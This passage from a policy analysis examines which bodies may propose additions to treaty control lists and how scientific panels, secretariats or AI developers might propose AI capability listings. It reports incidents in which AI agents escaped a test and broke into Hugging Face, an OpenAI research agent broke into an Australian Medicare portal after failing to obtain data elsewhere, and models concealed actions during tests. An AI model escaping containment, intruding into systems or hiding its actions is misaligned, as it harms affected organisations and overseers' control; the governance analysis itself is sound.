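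Switzerland can therefore submit a proposal in which it has no particular interest. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had no designated government to turn to in 2018. The Swiss role is only a partial solution, however. Under Article XV a party "may" propose, so Switzerland could presumably refuse. More importantly, the periodic review covers only species that are already listed. A committee that wants to add a new species has to persuade a government to propose it.

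Governments have a practical reason to listen when a committee asks them to sponsor a proposal, because the European Union, which has many votes at the conference, tends to support such proposals. Parties tabled 57 proposals for the 2019 meeting, 12 of them with the European Union as a proponent, and its position was that it would generally support those that came from the committees' work.

The main weakness is timing. The text of a proposal must reach the secretariat at least 150 days before the conference. For the meeting that opened in Samarkand on 24 November 2025, the deadline was 27 June. CITES's *Provisional publication of proposals to amend Appendices I and II* (2025), dated three days before that deadline, told parties that the secretariat would pass on each text as it arrived. The previous conference was in November 2022, so a committee that failed to find a sponsor in time would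 probably wait about three years, unless a government used the treaty's slower postal procedure between meetings.

It can also be hard to tell who wanted a change. CITES's *List of proposals for amendment of Appendices I and II* (2025) gives each proposal's proponents, but only governments can be proponents. Unless the entry or the supporting statement mentions the committee's request, a reader may mistake a scientific recommendation for national policy, or assume that a proposal from a government with strong commercial interests has no scientific backing.

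### Sponsors at the International Maritime Organization

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, admits industry associations and campaign groups as observers. A change to the shipping rules normally begins when an IMO committee accepts a proposal for a new "output", meaning an item of planned work. Under paragraph 4.10 of IMO's *Organization and method of work of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2025), a non-governmental organisation can propose a new output only if member states co-sponsor the proposal.

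The secretariat first checks a sponsor's proposal for completeness, and a document that fails this check goes no further. The chairs of the committees concerned then make a preliminary assessment, which has to be ready two weeks before the session. The committee can refuse the proposal because the subject is outside the IMO's mission, because the sponsors haven't shown a need for the work, or because they have neglected the effects on the people who operate ships. It can also postpone the work to the next two-year period. If it accepts the proposal, it must report this to the IMO Council for endorsement. IMO's *Revised Strategic Plan for the Organization* repeats this requirement for 2026 and 2027.

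The sponsorship rule gives states control over new work, but once a subject is on the agenda, observers can submit papers in their own name. The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect ships on behalf of governments, submitted and co-sponsored several papers for one environment committee meeting. One proposed an interpretation of when ships must begin testing their ballast water equipment.

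Industry expertise also shapes new proposals. In 2022 an IMO sub-committee invited states and international organisations to liaise with IACS on a proposal for new safety rules that shipping would need to reduce its carbon emissions. Belgium, the Cook Islands and other sponsors responded with the *Proposal for a new output to facilitate a regulatory framework* (2023). The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, lists a *Proposal for a new output to revise MSC-MEPC.3* among its submissions. A review of 7,602 past incidents had revealed shortcomings in the categories that governments use to report accidents, and people who don't work with the data could easily miss them.

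The same rule applies to campaign groups, but they probably find it harder to satisfy. Many ships sail under the flags of countries that earn fees from foreign owners, which gives those countries a reason to help the industry with a proposal. A group that wants stricter rules needs a government willing to annoy shipowners. Co-sponsorship therefore protects the public much more when the government examines the proposal first than when it signs whatever its shipping registry recommends.

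The IMO's convention on anti-fouling paints, which ship operators use to keep barnacles off hulls, has a control list in Annex 1, but only a party may propose an addition to it. Observer organisations can join the technical group that reviews a proposal, but a new output they co-sponsored would not by itself put a paint on the list.

### Conditions on the right

Some treaties let non-state bodies start a change. WADA is the clearest case outside the drug conventions, because the Director-General must treat its changes as proposed amendments and the parties must object to stop them. The IAEA secretariat can raise a material with the Board but can't require a decision. The CITES committees and the IMO's observers need a government to act with them.

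In each case states have limited what the outside body can change. WADA can use Article 34 to start changes to the Prohibited List and the standards on medical exemptions, but only states can propose amendments to the treaty's main text. The IAEA Board can add materials to a definition, but doing so doesn't change the purpose of safeguards. The periodic review under CITES covers only species that are already listed.

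States can also refuse the result, and several of these treaties let a single state opt out even after the others have agreed. This makes it less risky to let an outsider propose a change, but if the countries with the most athletes, neptunium or wildlife trade opt out, additions to the list will have little effect where they matter most.

The remaining condition is government control over the proposer. The more control governments have, the stronger the right to propose seems to be. Governments hold half the seats at WADA, pay half its core budget and accept a procedure in which its proposals normally pass. They have no comparable control over a shipping association or a campaign group, so they require a state's signature before the IMO will consider opening the subject. These are only a few treaties, and their drafters had many other reasons for their choices. Still, none of them lets a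 private body that governments don't help run, such as an AI company, propose a listing by itself.

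## Scientific bodies and secretariats as proposers of AI capability listings

The UN drug conventions let an expert body start the listing process without a government acting for it. No AI treaty is known to do the same. The nearest equivalent is a weaker power in the European Union's AI Act, which lets a panel of scientists send the European Commission a formal warning about a particular AI model. The Act is regional law, and its panel warns about models, whereas a treaty list would name capabilities. Even so, the panel's rules cover practical questions that treaty drafters would face, such as how many experts must agree and what the recipient of a warning must do.

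### The EU's qualified alert

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as those behind the best-known chatbots. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for these models with advice from the scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after applications closed, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms, and the Commission describes most of them as academics.

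The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". A model meets those conditions if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

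The second ground for an alert is the closest the EU comes to a listing procedure. Such an alert can lead the Commission to designate the model as one with systemic risk and add it to a published list. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

But an alert must concern an existing model. The panel must give a point of contact at the company that provides the model, the facts, and its reasons for the alert. Experts who expected a dangerous capability to appear next year could not issue an alert about it, whereas the INCB was able to propose precursors that no trafficker was known to have used.

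The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert, or 31 votes on a full panel. Members can start preparing an alert at any time. If three of them ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders. Members do this work unpaid because the Commission pays experts only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

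The panel also can't demand documents from a developer itself and has to ask the AI Office to have the Commission do so. Twenty members, one third of the panel, must authorise that request, and the AI Office can refuse it as unnecessary or disproportionate. If the panel suspects a danger, it may therefore have to make its case from published research and what people tell it at hearings.

### What the AI Office must do with an alert

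The AI Office has two weeks to evaluate an alert and decide whether to act. It can demand information from the developer, have the model tested or ask the developer to take safety measures. Before doing any of these it must inform the AI Board, on which the EU's member states sit. If it decides not to act, it closes the alert.

The AI Office can postpone the two-week deadline by asking for more information, because a request can make an alert incomplete and the two weeks run only from the receipt of a complete one. The European Commission's rules set no limit on how often the office may ask.

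A more serious gap is that the rules don't require the AI Office to explain why it has closed an alert, even though the panel must justify raising one. The Office does have to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a developer's documents or a national authority's request for the panel's help.

The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, also has a say in the rules the panel uses to vote on them. It provides the panel's secretariat jointly with the Commission's research centre, and the panel needs the secretariat's agreement to adopt its rules of procedure, including those on voting.

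### No known alert by late November 2026

The panel is not known to have issued an alert in its first six months, although there were incidents that could have prompted one. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at the American developer OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anthropic, another American developer, reported similar incidents during its tests.

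The panel held a special meeting about such incidents on 9 October. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to 23 November doesn't mention an alert, but this doesn't prove there was none, because the rules on publishing the panel's opinions don't clearly cover alerts.

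These months are a weak test of the power to issue alerts. The AI Office can act without an alert, and it had already sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Newspapers had also already reported the incidents that an alert would have covered.

An alert might have saved some time. The Commission sent its specific questions about the incidents on 6 November, four weeks after the special meeting. A complete alert issued at that meeting would have required a decision by 23 October, but the panel would first have had to write it and get 31 votes.

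The panel may also have been discouraged by legal doubt over whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this doubt by applying its list to systems in development as well as those on the market.

### Scientists who may assess but not recommend

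Scientists have less formal power at the global level. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out its mandate. The panel's 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, must produce one summary report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can also publish thematic briefs when they think it necessary. Their task is to synthesise existing research, so they probably cannot test models themselves, and they are not allowed to deal with military AI.

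Proposing that a capability be listed means asking states to restrict it, which is hard to reconcile with a non-prescriptive mandate. The United Nations' *FAQ* says the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. It also describes the panel as an early-warning system, a role the panel performed on 21 September 2026 when it published its first brief, on the Hugging Face attack.

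The panel can't make recommendations, but its brief was blunt. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reports the panel's finding that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable agents. The panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, but did not predict a severe loss of control. In the same announcement, one member, Qinghua Lu, said that existing safeguards need to be adapted and new ones developed. That statement is effectively a recommendation, so there is little difference between what the panel can say and the recommendations it can't make.

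The brief appeared 18 days before the EU panel's special meeting on the same kind of incident. Scientists may agree more easily on a warning that has no legal consequences.

The International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, is similarly limited. It summarises research on risks and safeguards but makes no policy recommendations. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one.

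A treaty could still use these bodies without asking them to prescribe anything. It could require a review committee to consider listing a specified capability if the UN panel found that an AI system had it. The Rotterdam Convention's duty to report national bans works in much the same way. But scientists might word a finding more cautiously if they knew it would trigger a review.

States could also change the mandate. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

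### Who may start a change under AI treaties and drafts

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law gives scientists no right to propose changes. Under Article 28, any party can propose an amendment, as can the Conference of the Parties and the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council's member governments. The Council's Secretary General passes proposals on but can't make them. If the Committee of Ministers approves an amendment, it takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

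The Committee of Ministers includes governments that have not joined the convention, so a state can help propose an amendment that won't bind it. The right to propose amendments is therefore somewhat wider than under the Stockholm Convention, but it still belongs only to governments and bodies made up of them. The Council of Europe convention has no list of restricted capabilities, and adding one by amendment would require every party's acceptance.

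The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025 under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used to train an AI model and prohibit some kinds of research. Inspectors can check computing power more easily than capabilities, because they can count chips and monitor their use. But the cap becomes too loose when developers learn to get the same results with less computing power, and the institute's researchers concede that new methods could make the agreement less effective. The power to start a revision would therefore matter as much under this draft as under a treaty with a capability list. The staff who monitor the chips would be among the first to notice that a cap was out of date.

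A later proposal is less specific. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted a call for states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The call, as he described it, leaves open who would determine that a system had crossed a threshold. Whoever did would hold something close to a right of initiative, because that finding would oblige governments to meet.

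### What scientists might see and states might not raise

One argument for letting a scientific body propose listings is that governments miss evidence. At the end of July 2026, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But in November, ECO reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had told reporters that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall view, and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The AI Office can legally demand such information from developers, so governments without that power are probably worse informed.

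Scientists would not necessarily have known sooner, because the EU panel depends on the AI Office for confidential documents and the UN panel works from existing research. They are more likely to have an advantage in recognising what scattered results mean. Suppose three developers in three countries each report that a model has concealed its actions during a test. Each government might treat the behaviour reported to it as a technical fault, while specialists who read all three reports could see the same dangerous capability emerging.

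Even governments that know about a dangerous capability may have reasons not to propose listing it. The state with the best evidence will often be the one whose company built the system, or an ally that relies on that company. A listing would burden the company, and the proposal could show rivals that the capability is achievable. If only parties may propose, all the informed states can stay silent, as they may have done over novichoks before 2018. The problem could be worse with AI because few countries have companies that build the most capable models.

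In its preliminary report of July 2026, the UN panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). A government that proposes a listing on early evidence risks a quarrel with the developer's home state over a danger that may turn out not to exist. A panel of scientists risks its reputation but has no trade or alliance to lose. However, the review committee would have to reject the panel's early proposals unless the treaty's listing criteria accepted early evidence.

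### Objections to a scientific proposer

Governments that ratified a treaty giving a few dozen scientists the right to propose listings would have legally agreed to let them set the agenda, though they may object that they never did. The deciding body could still reject every proposal, and an opt-out could protect a state that lost the vote.

That answer understates the burden a pending proposal places on a state. Even if it fails, a proposal takes up a review committee's time and may lower a company's value. It also makes governments take a public position on something they would rather have left alone. A more convincing reply is to limit the panel's right to propose. A treaty could allow its panel only a few proposals a year, or require two thirds of the members to support each one. On a panel of 60, that would mean 40 votes instead of the 31 that the EU requires for an alert.

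The choice of members also matters. At least four fifths of the EU panel must be nationals of the EU and a few neighbouring countries, which is reasonable for a body that enforces EU law. A global treaty whose panel favoured one region in this way would soon face complaints that the region was setting the agenda for everyone. The UN panel, by contrast, has members from all five UN regions and no more than two of any nationality.

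Dependence on the laboratories is a harder problem, because many of the people who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them. The EU panel excludes those companies' employees and anyone whose contract with one could affect their independence, and it requires members to publish their interests. *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), which announced the appointments, says that members have experience in frontier AI and industry, so past work in the field evidently does not disqualify a candidate.

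The UN panel requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but doesn't exclude company staff. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says its members come from the private sector, government, academia, civil society and international organisations. One of them is Joelle Barral, an executive at the AI developer Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. No more than two members may share an affiliation. The General Assembly's resolution encourages private companies to help fund the panel, as long as the contributions are public.

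These arrangements are acceptable for a panel that writes reports, because readers can allow for a member's interests and a company's knowledge can be useful. They would be much harder to defend if the panel's vote could start a restriction on a member's employer or that employer's main competitor. A panel with the right to propose listings should probably follow the EU's rule.

Excluding employees doesn't remove all dependence, since academics may rely on a company for access to its models or hope to work there. The majority requirement offers some protection. A company with two allies on a panel of 60 would need 29 more votes to start a case against a rival. It would also need many more allies than those two to block a case against itself.

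A proposer also need not be as impartial as a judge, because a biased proposal can still be correct and a separate review committee could check whether it is. The treaty would have to keep the proposing and reviewing bodies separate, which the 1988 drug convention doesn't do. That could be difficult because the field is small, and Bengio's three positions show how often governments and institutions turn to the same people.

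Experts can depend on governments as well. The Commission appoints the EU panel's chair on the panel's recommendation and decides every two years which members to reappoint. Members may not take instructions from anyone, but a member who wants another term has a reason not to annoy the Commission. A longer, non-renewable term would remove that pressure. The UN panel's findings need no UN approval, and the panel's secretariat doesn't direct its scientific work.

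Scientists might also raise too many alarms. After a former Anthropic employee claimed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, The Straits Times reported that several UN panel members warned against apocalyptic language. Bengio said experts still disagree about how far they can extrapolate from present evidence. A proposal based on a contested extrapolation could fail and make the next one easier to ignore. The panel could reduce that risk by publishing its members' dissents along with its evidence. The EU system also usefully allows its panel to correct or withdraw an alert.

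### Secretariats

A secretariat has some advantages over a panel. Its staff work full-time and can act without assembling a majority of busy experts. In an AI treaty, they might also receive incident reports from every party, though the secretariat would need enough people to read them. Financial Express reported that the AI Office gained 38 more staff in the summer of 2026 to oversee developers. The UN, by contrast, has to support its scientific panel from existing resources.

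Governments sometimes want an official to propose a listing before any state does, as Russia wanted after the Salisbury attack. This can spare states a quarrel over which of them should make the accusation.

A scientific panel needs a majority to propose a listing, but the executive head of a secretariat can decide alone and depends on governments for reappointment and money. The head would probably hesitate to propose listing a capability that only a powerful state's companies had achieved, and might be bolder with a weak state. A treaty could replace this discretion with a duty. For example, the secretariat might have to propose a listing once it had confirmed reports of the same capability from developers in two countries. A clear duty would leave less room for favouritism and make it harder to blame the official, but someone would have to define the capability in advance, well enough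 for the secretariat to recognise it.

The most serious objection is that developers could be less open with inspectors whose organisation can also propose listings. An AI treaty would probably need inspectors, because states can't easily see what a rival is training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft makes verification central because the parties would not trust each other. Inspectors learn most when people tell them more than the minimum. A developer that finds an odd test result may be willing to discuss it with an inspector, but less so if the inspector's organisation can use the conversation to propose a restriction on the developer's product. The developer's government may then allow inspectors only the minimum access the treaty requires.

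The usual remedy is to separate the two jobs within the secretariat and bar the unit that writes proposals from using inspection data. The EU already has a similar rule for its panel. Experts who receive a developer's documents must declare that they will use them only for the stated purpose, and only the members working on that task may see them.

Some existing bodies, including the INCB and the AI Office, combine these roles. The AI Office receives incident reports, can start proceedings that lead to fines and helps to run the panel that sends it alerts. Neither body is a close parallel. Most of what governments tell the INCB concerns traffickers, whom they want to stop, while an AI inspector would examine companies that governments want to protect. A company can escape the AI Office only by giving up the European market, but a state can refuse to join a treaty or withdraw from it.

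Separation also means that if inspectors discover a dangerous capability, their colleagues can't use the discovery to propose a listing, even though this is the case where the secretariat knows most. Without separation, the secretariat may lose the access that led to the discovery. A full right to propose therefore seems unwise for a secretariat that also inspects. It could instead tell the scientific panel in general terms that a subject deserves attention, and leave the experts to build a case from evidence they can share.

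### Advice, a reasoned answer or a full right

Drafters could give a scientific body a power between silence and a full right to propose. The table compares three possible powers, and the middle row shows an alert stronger than the EU's.

| Power | Nearest example | What the recipient must do | If no state wants to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | UN panel's reports and briefs | Nothing | The warning may go unanswered |
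| Alert with a reasoned answer by a deadline | EU qualified alert, which has a deadline but no duty to explain a refusal | Decide in time and give reasons | States must defend their refusal, but no review starts |
| Full right to propose | WHO and INCB under the drug conventions | Process the proposal | The review goes ahead, and states can still reject the listing |

Advice requires the least of governments, and scientists can give it quickly. But governments can praise the science and do nothing, or take months to act, as they did after the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's advice on novichoks.

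Requiring a reasoned answer would make an alert harder to ignore. Alerts would have to go to a body that meets often, such as an executive council, since a conference held every year or two can't respond within weeks. The council should be able to pause the deadline only once, to ask for more information. Some alerts would describe weaknesses that criminals could exploit, so the council might publish a summary of its reasons and keep the details confidential. The scientists should also be able to raise an alert about a capability that no model yet has, which the EU panel cannot do.

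If the council refused to act, any single party could start a review by adopting the panel's file as its own proposal. This would particularly help governments that have no laboratory to test AI systems, because the experts would already have done most of the work.

The alert would still fail if no state was willing to propose the listing. How likely that is depends on which states have joined the treaty. A treaty with 150 parties would include many countries without a large AI industry, and one of them might well sponsor the proposal despite pressure from the developer's home state. In an agreement among a handful of AI powers, every party might have a company to protect. Giving the scientific body a full right to propose listings would help most in that case, but those governments are also the most likely to resist it.

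A treaty could give them part of what they want by treating an unanswered alert as a proposal. If the council missed its deadline or gave no reasons, the review committee would have to consider the panel's file as though a party had submitted it. The council could still keep a capability off the agenda, but only by giving its reasons on time.

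## AI developers as proposers

A scientific panel can work only with evidence that developers publish or that a regulator makes them disclose. Developers test their models long before release, so one obvious remedy is to let them propose listings themselves. No treaty compared so far gives that power to an ordinary company, though the World Anti-Doping Agency is a near exception.

### What developers know first

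Outsiders usually get access to a model when it is released, or shortly before if its developer invites them. By then the developer may have run it for months, often in versions without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI, for instance, classified the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra under its own safety framework before the public could use the model.

Some evidence exists only inside AI companies. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company's agents could already do some tasks that take skilled researchers several days. Outsiders can test an agent on published problems, but they can't easily measure how much of a company's research its agents are doing.

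Developers may also anticipate dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote as Anthropic's chief executive that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and he acknowledged that people accuse his company of hype. Still, a review committee could examine such a forecast and the data behind it far more closely than readers of an essay can.

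Competition law gives developers another reason to want a public channel. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a safety test, its developer should pause work on it and other developers should pause work on similar models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that an American court might treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to restrict output, which is illegal whatever its benefits. The risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. A developer that wants the whole industry to stop at some capability can't safely arrange this with its rivals, but it could ask a treaty body to require it.

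### The Medicare portal breach

All this assumes that a developer knows what its models have done and wants to disclose it. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that the agent did this after trying and failing to get non-public data from another agency, and that it retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

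A developer can hold evidence of a breach for weeks without knowing it. OpenAI's logs contained the evidence from the first day, but its security team recorded the incident only by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Nobody outside OpenAI was better placed to find the breach, and the Australian agencies had missed it.

The next delay is harder to excuse. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian government. Its email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September in an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff noticed it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. Ministers weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September, according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach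 of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and how OpenAI had notified the government.

The public extract from the email reads like an ordinary bug report, describing how the model made the server carry out instructions and listing what the model read. A treaty body would have been more interested in the agent's conduct, since it had an innocent research task and broke into the server when it couldn't get the data. A duty to notify would need to specify that notifications describe such conduct, and name an office that will read them.

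OpenAI sent the email on 9 September, US time, the same day Lehane published a post calling for a law requiring "prompt written notice to affected parties" when a model under development or evaluation gets past another organisation's security. He said OpenAI had already advocated this in California. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the state in about the third week of August to add rules to its AI safety law, SB 53. If that request included the notice rule, OpenAI was asking for a duty of prompt notice before it had told Australia about a breach already in its records.

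Whoever drafts a rule also chooses the words that limit it. Under Lehane's proposal, the duty would apply only if the model had "materially" accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. Australia's deputy prime minister described the Medicare data as "not particularly sensitive", so a company could argue that a similar breach fell outside the rule. OpenAI did notify Australia, and there is no sign that it would make that argument.

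This was not the only delay. OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had hijacked a German website and had kept quiet about it, according to *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model hacking outside systems. A right to propose would probably have changed none of this, because the companies were already free to speak.

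### Do developers back rules that suit them?

A developer that does propose a rule may choose one that hurts its rivals more than itself. Two California laws from September 2026 are a weak test of this. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. OpenAI endorsed both on 9 September, the day the governor signed them.

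Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, and an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The immediate burden falls on auditors. OpenAI endorsed both bills after the legislature had passed them, too late to shape them. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company had previously lobbied against some of the four state bills it backed that day. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the two audit bills because it feared a separate set of Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

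SB 53, the 2025 safety law, is a better test, at least for Anthropic, which supported it before it passed. The law requires large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish safety frameworks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that this covers about five to eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic therefore backed duties that applied to itself and its biggest competitors but not to small ones. That is hard to reconcile with the claim, which NDTV attributes to critics close to the White House, that the companies want rules to raise smaller competitors' costs.

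OpenAI's record is more mixed. In a letter, OpenAI (2025) asked California not to duplicate requirements such as those in the EU code that the company intended to sign. In April 2026 it supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*). In June it published a blueprint for a federal framework in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). By September it wanted mandatory national rules. Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. That is a fair reason, but the summer's incidents had also made regulation more likely regardless of what OpenAI said.

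Later that month, executives of leading AI companies went to Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Publicly endorsing a policy takes little effort, and a company can endorse policies that conflict with each other.

The subtler danger is that a company will write an entry around its own safeguards. Lehane called monitoring the most urgent place to start on industry standards. OpenAI had introduced monitoring of everything Astra does, including its written reasoning. If a listing made such monitoring compulsory, OpenAI would already have much of what it needed, while a rival whose models don't reason in readable text might have to redesign them. Monitoring may well be the best protection available, so the entry could be both sound and self-serving.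 OpenAI evidently sees the problem, as Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes the company's view that standards must "accommodate different technical approaches".

Anthropic's proposals raise a similar question about open-weight developers, which publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can run them. According to a summary by BestHub, Anthropic would require developers above certain thresholds to protect their model weights. Closed developers already do this, but an open-weight developer above the threshold would have to stop publishing its weights to comply.

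A proposal is more believable if the proposer has already accepted the burden it would impose. The Rotterdam Convention applies this principle by asking governments to ban a chemical before they submit a notification about it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic says it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and now waits 14 days before using a new model to research its successor. These steps make the company's proposals somewhat more believable, but a company chooses such sacrifices itself and outsiders have trouble checking them. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

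### How CFC producers came to support controls

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows how much a company's interest in a global rule can change. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed a health hazard. It then spent more than a decade disputing the need for further controls. Around 1980, when American regulation looked less likely, it largely gave up its search for substitutes.

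In September 1986 an American industry alliance accepted a global limit on the growth of CFC production, and DuPont soon called for international limits too. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole the year before. American producers also faced possible national controls that would not apply to their foreign competitors. DuPont said it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

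The Montreal Protocol of 1987 went further than the alliance had proposed, requiring industrial countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. As late as 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel led by NASA reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

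Only a party to the Montreal Protocol may propose adding a substance, although industry experts sit on the protocol's technical panels. If DuPont had also had the right to make proposals, it would probably not have used it before 1986. It might then have proposed a cap on CFC growth, and governments could have found it harder to agree on a 50% cut with that weaker proposal already under discussion. Industry support did help the treaty, but governments were already negotiating by the time it came.

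DuPont's rivals distrusted its change of mind. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that European industrialists suspected that American companies had secretly developed substitutes. The suspicion was probably wrong, since DuPont had mostly stopped looking for substitutes. A developer that proposes an AI listing can expect the same reaction from other countries' companies, even if its motives are good.

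The substitutes for CFCs later had to be controlled too. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and producers wanted to keep selling them for decades. In 1992 the parties agreed to phase them out. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), another group of substitutes, do not deplete ozone but do warm the climate, and the parties added them to the controls in 2016. A company that sells an approved alternative has little reason to propose listing it.

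University chemists could discover the danger of CFCs from published chemistry, and other scientists could measure ozone in the open air, but nobody outside an AI company can study its unreleased models in this way. By staying silent, an AI developer may therefore be able to hold back both the science and the political response, whereas DuPont could slow only the political response.

### Notification under Article 52 of the AI Act

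The European Union already requires developers to report some models without being asked. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the systemic-risk category. Passing the Act's computing threshold is enough to trigger this duty. The provider must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of it becoming clear that the model will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the deadline can fall before training ends.

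When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the category. The Commission can also designate models on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. Providers of these models can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new, detailed reasons. A provider that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

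There is no public record of a particular notification, or of a provider arguing that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk category. This absence is weak evidence of how often companies have used Article 52, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models but not the notifications.

A developer can't easily avoid the duty by forming no opinion, since it knows how much computing power it has bought and used. Article 52 resembles the Rotterdam Convention's duty to report bans in this respect. But computing power is only a rough sign of capability. The Commission learns that a large model exists or soon will, and must find out by other means whether the model can do things such as break into a power grid. Article 52 also doesn't let a provider propose a new category of dangerous capability.

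A treaty could instead tie the duty to test results, for example by giving a developer two weeks to report that a model had passed a specified hacking test, whether or not the capability was already listed. But a company that feared the result might not run the test, so the treaty would have to require the tests as well as the reporting. Even then, a company may do only the minimum. The blogger thezvi claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and follows another in practice.

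### Who the laboratories think should set thresholds

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have asked for a formal right to propose international thresholds. Both say governments should make the final decision and want the United States to take the lead.

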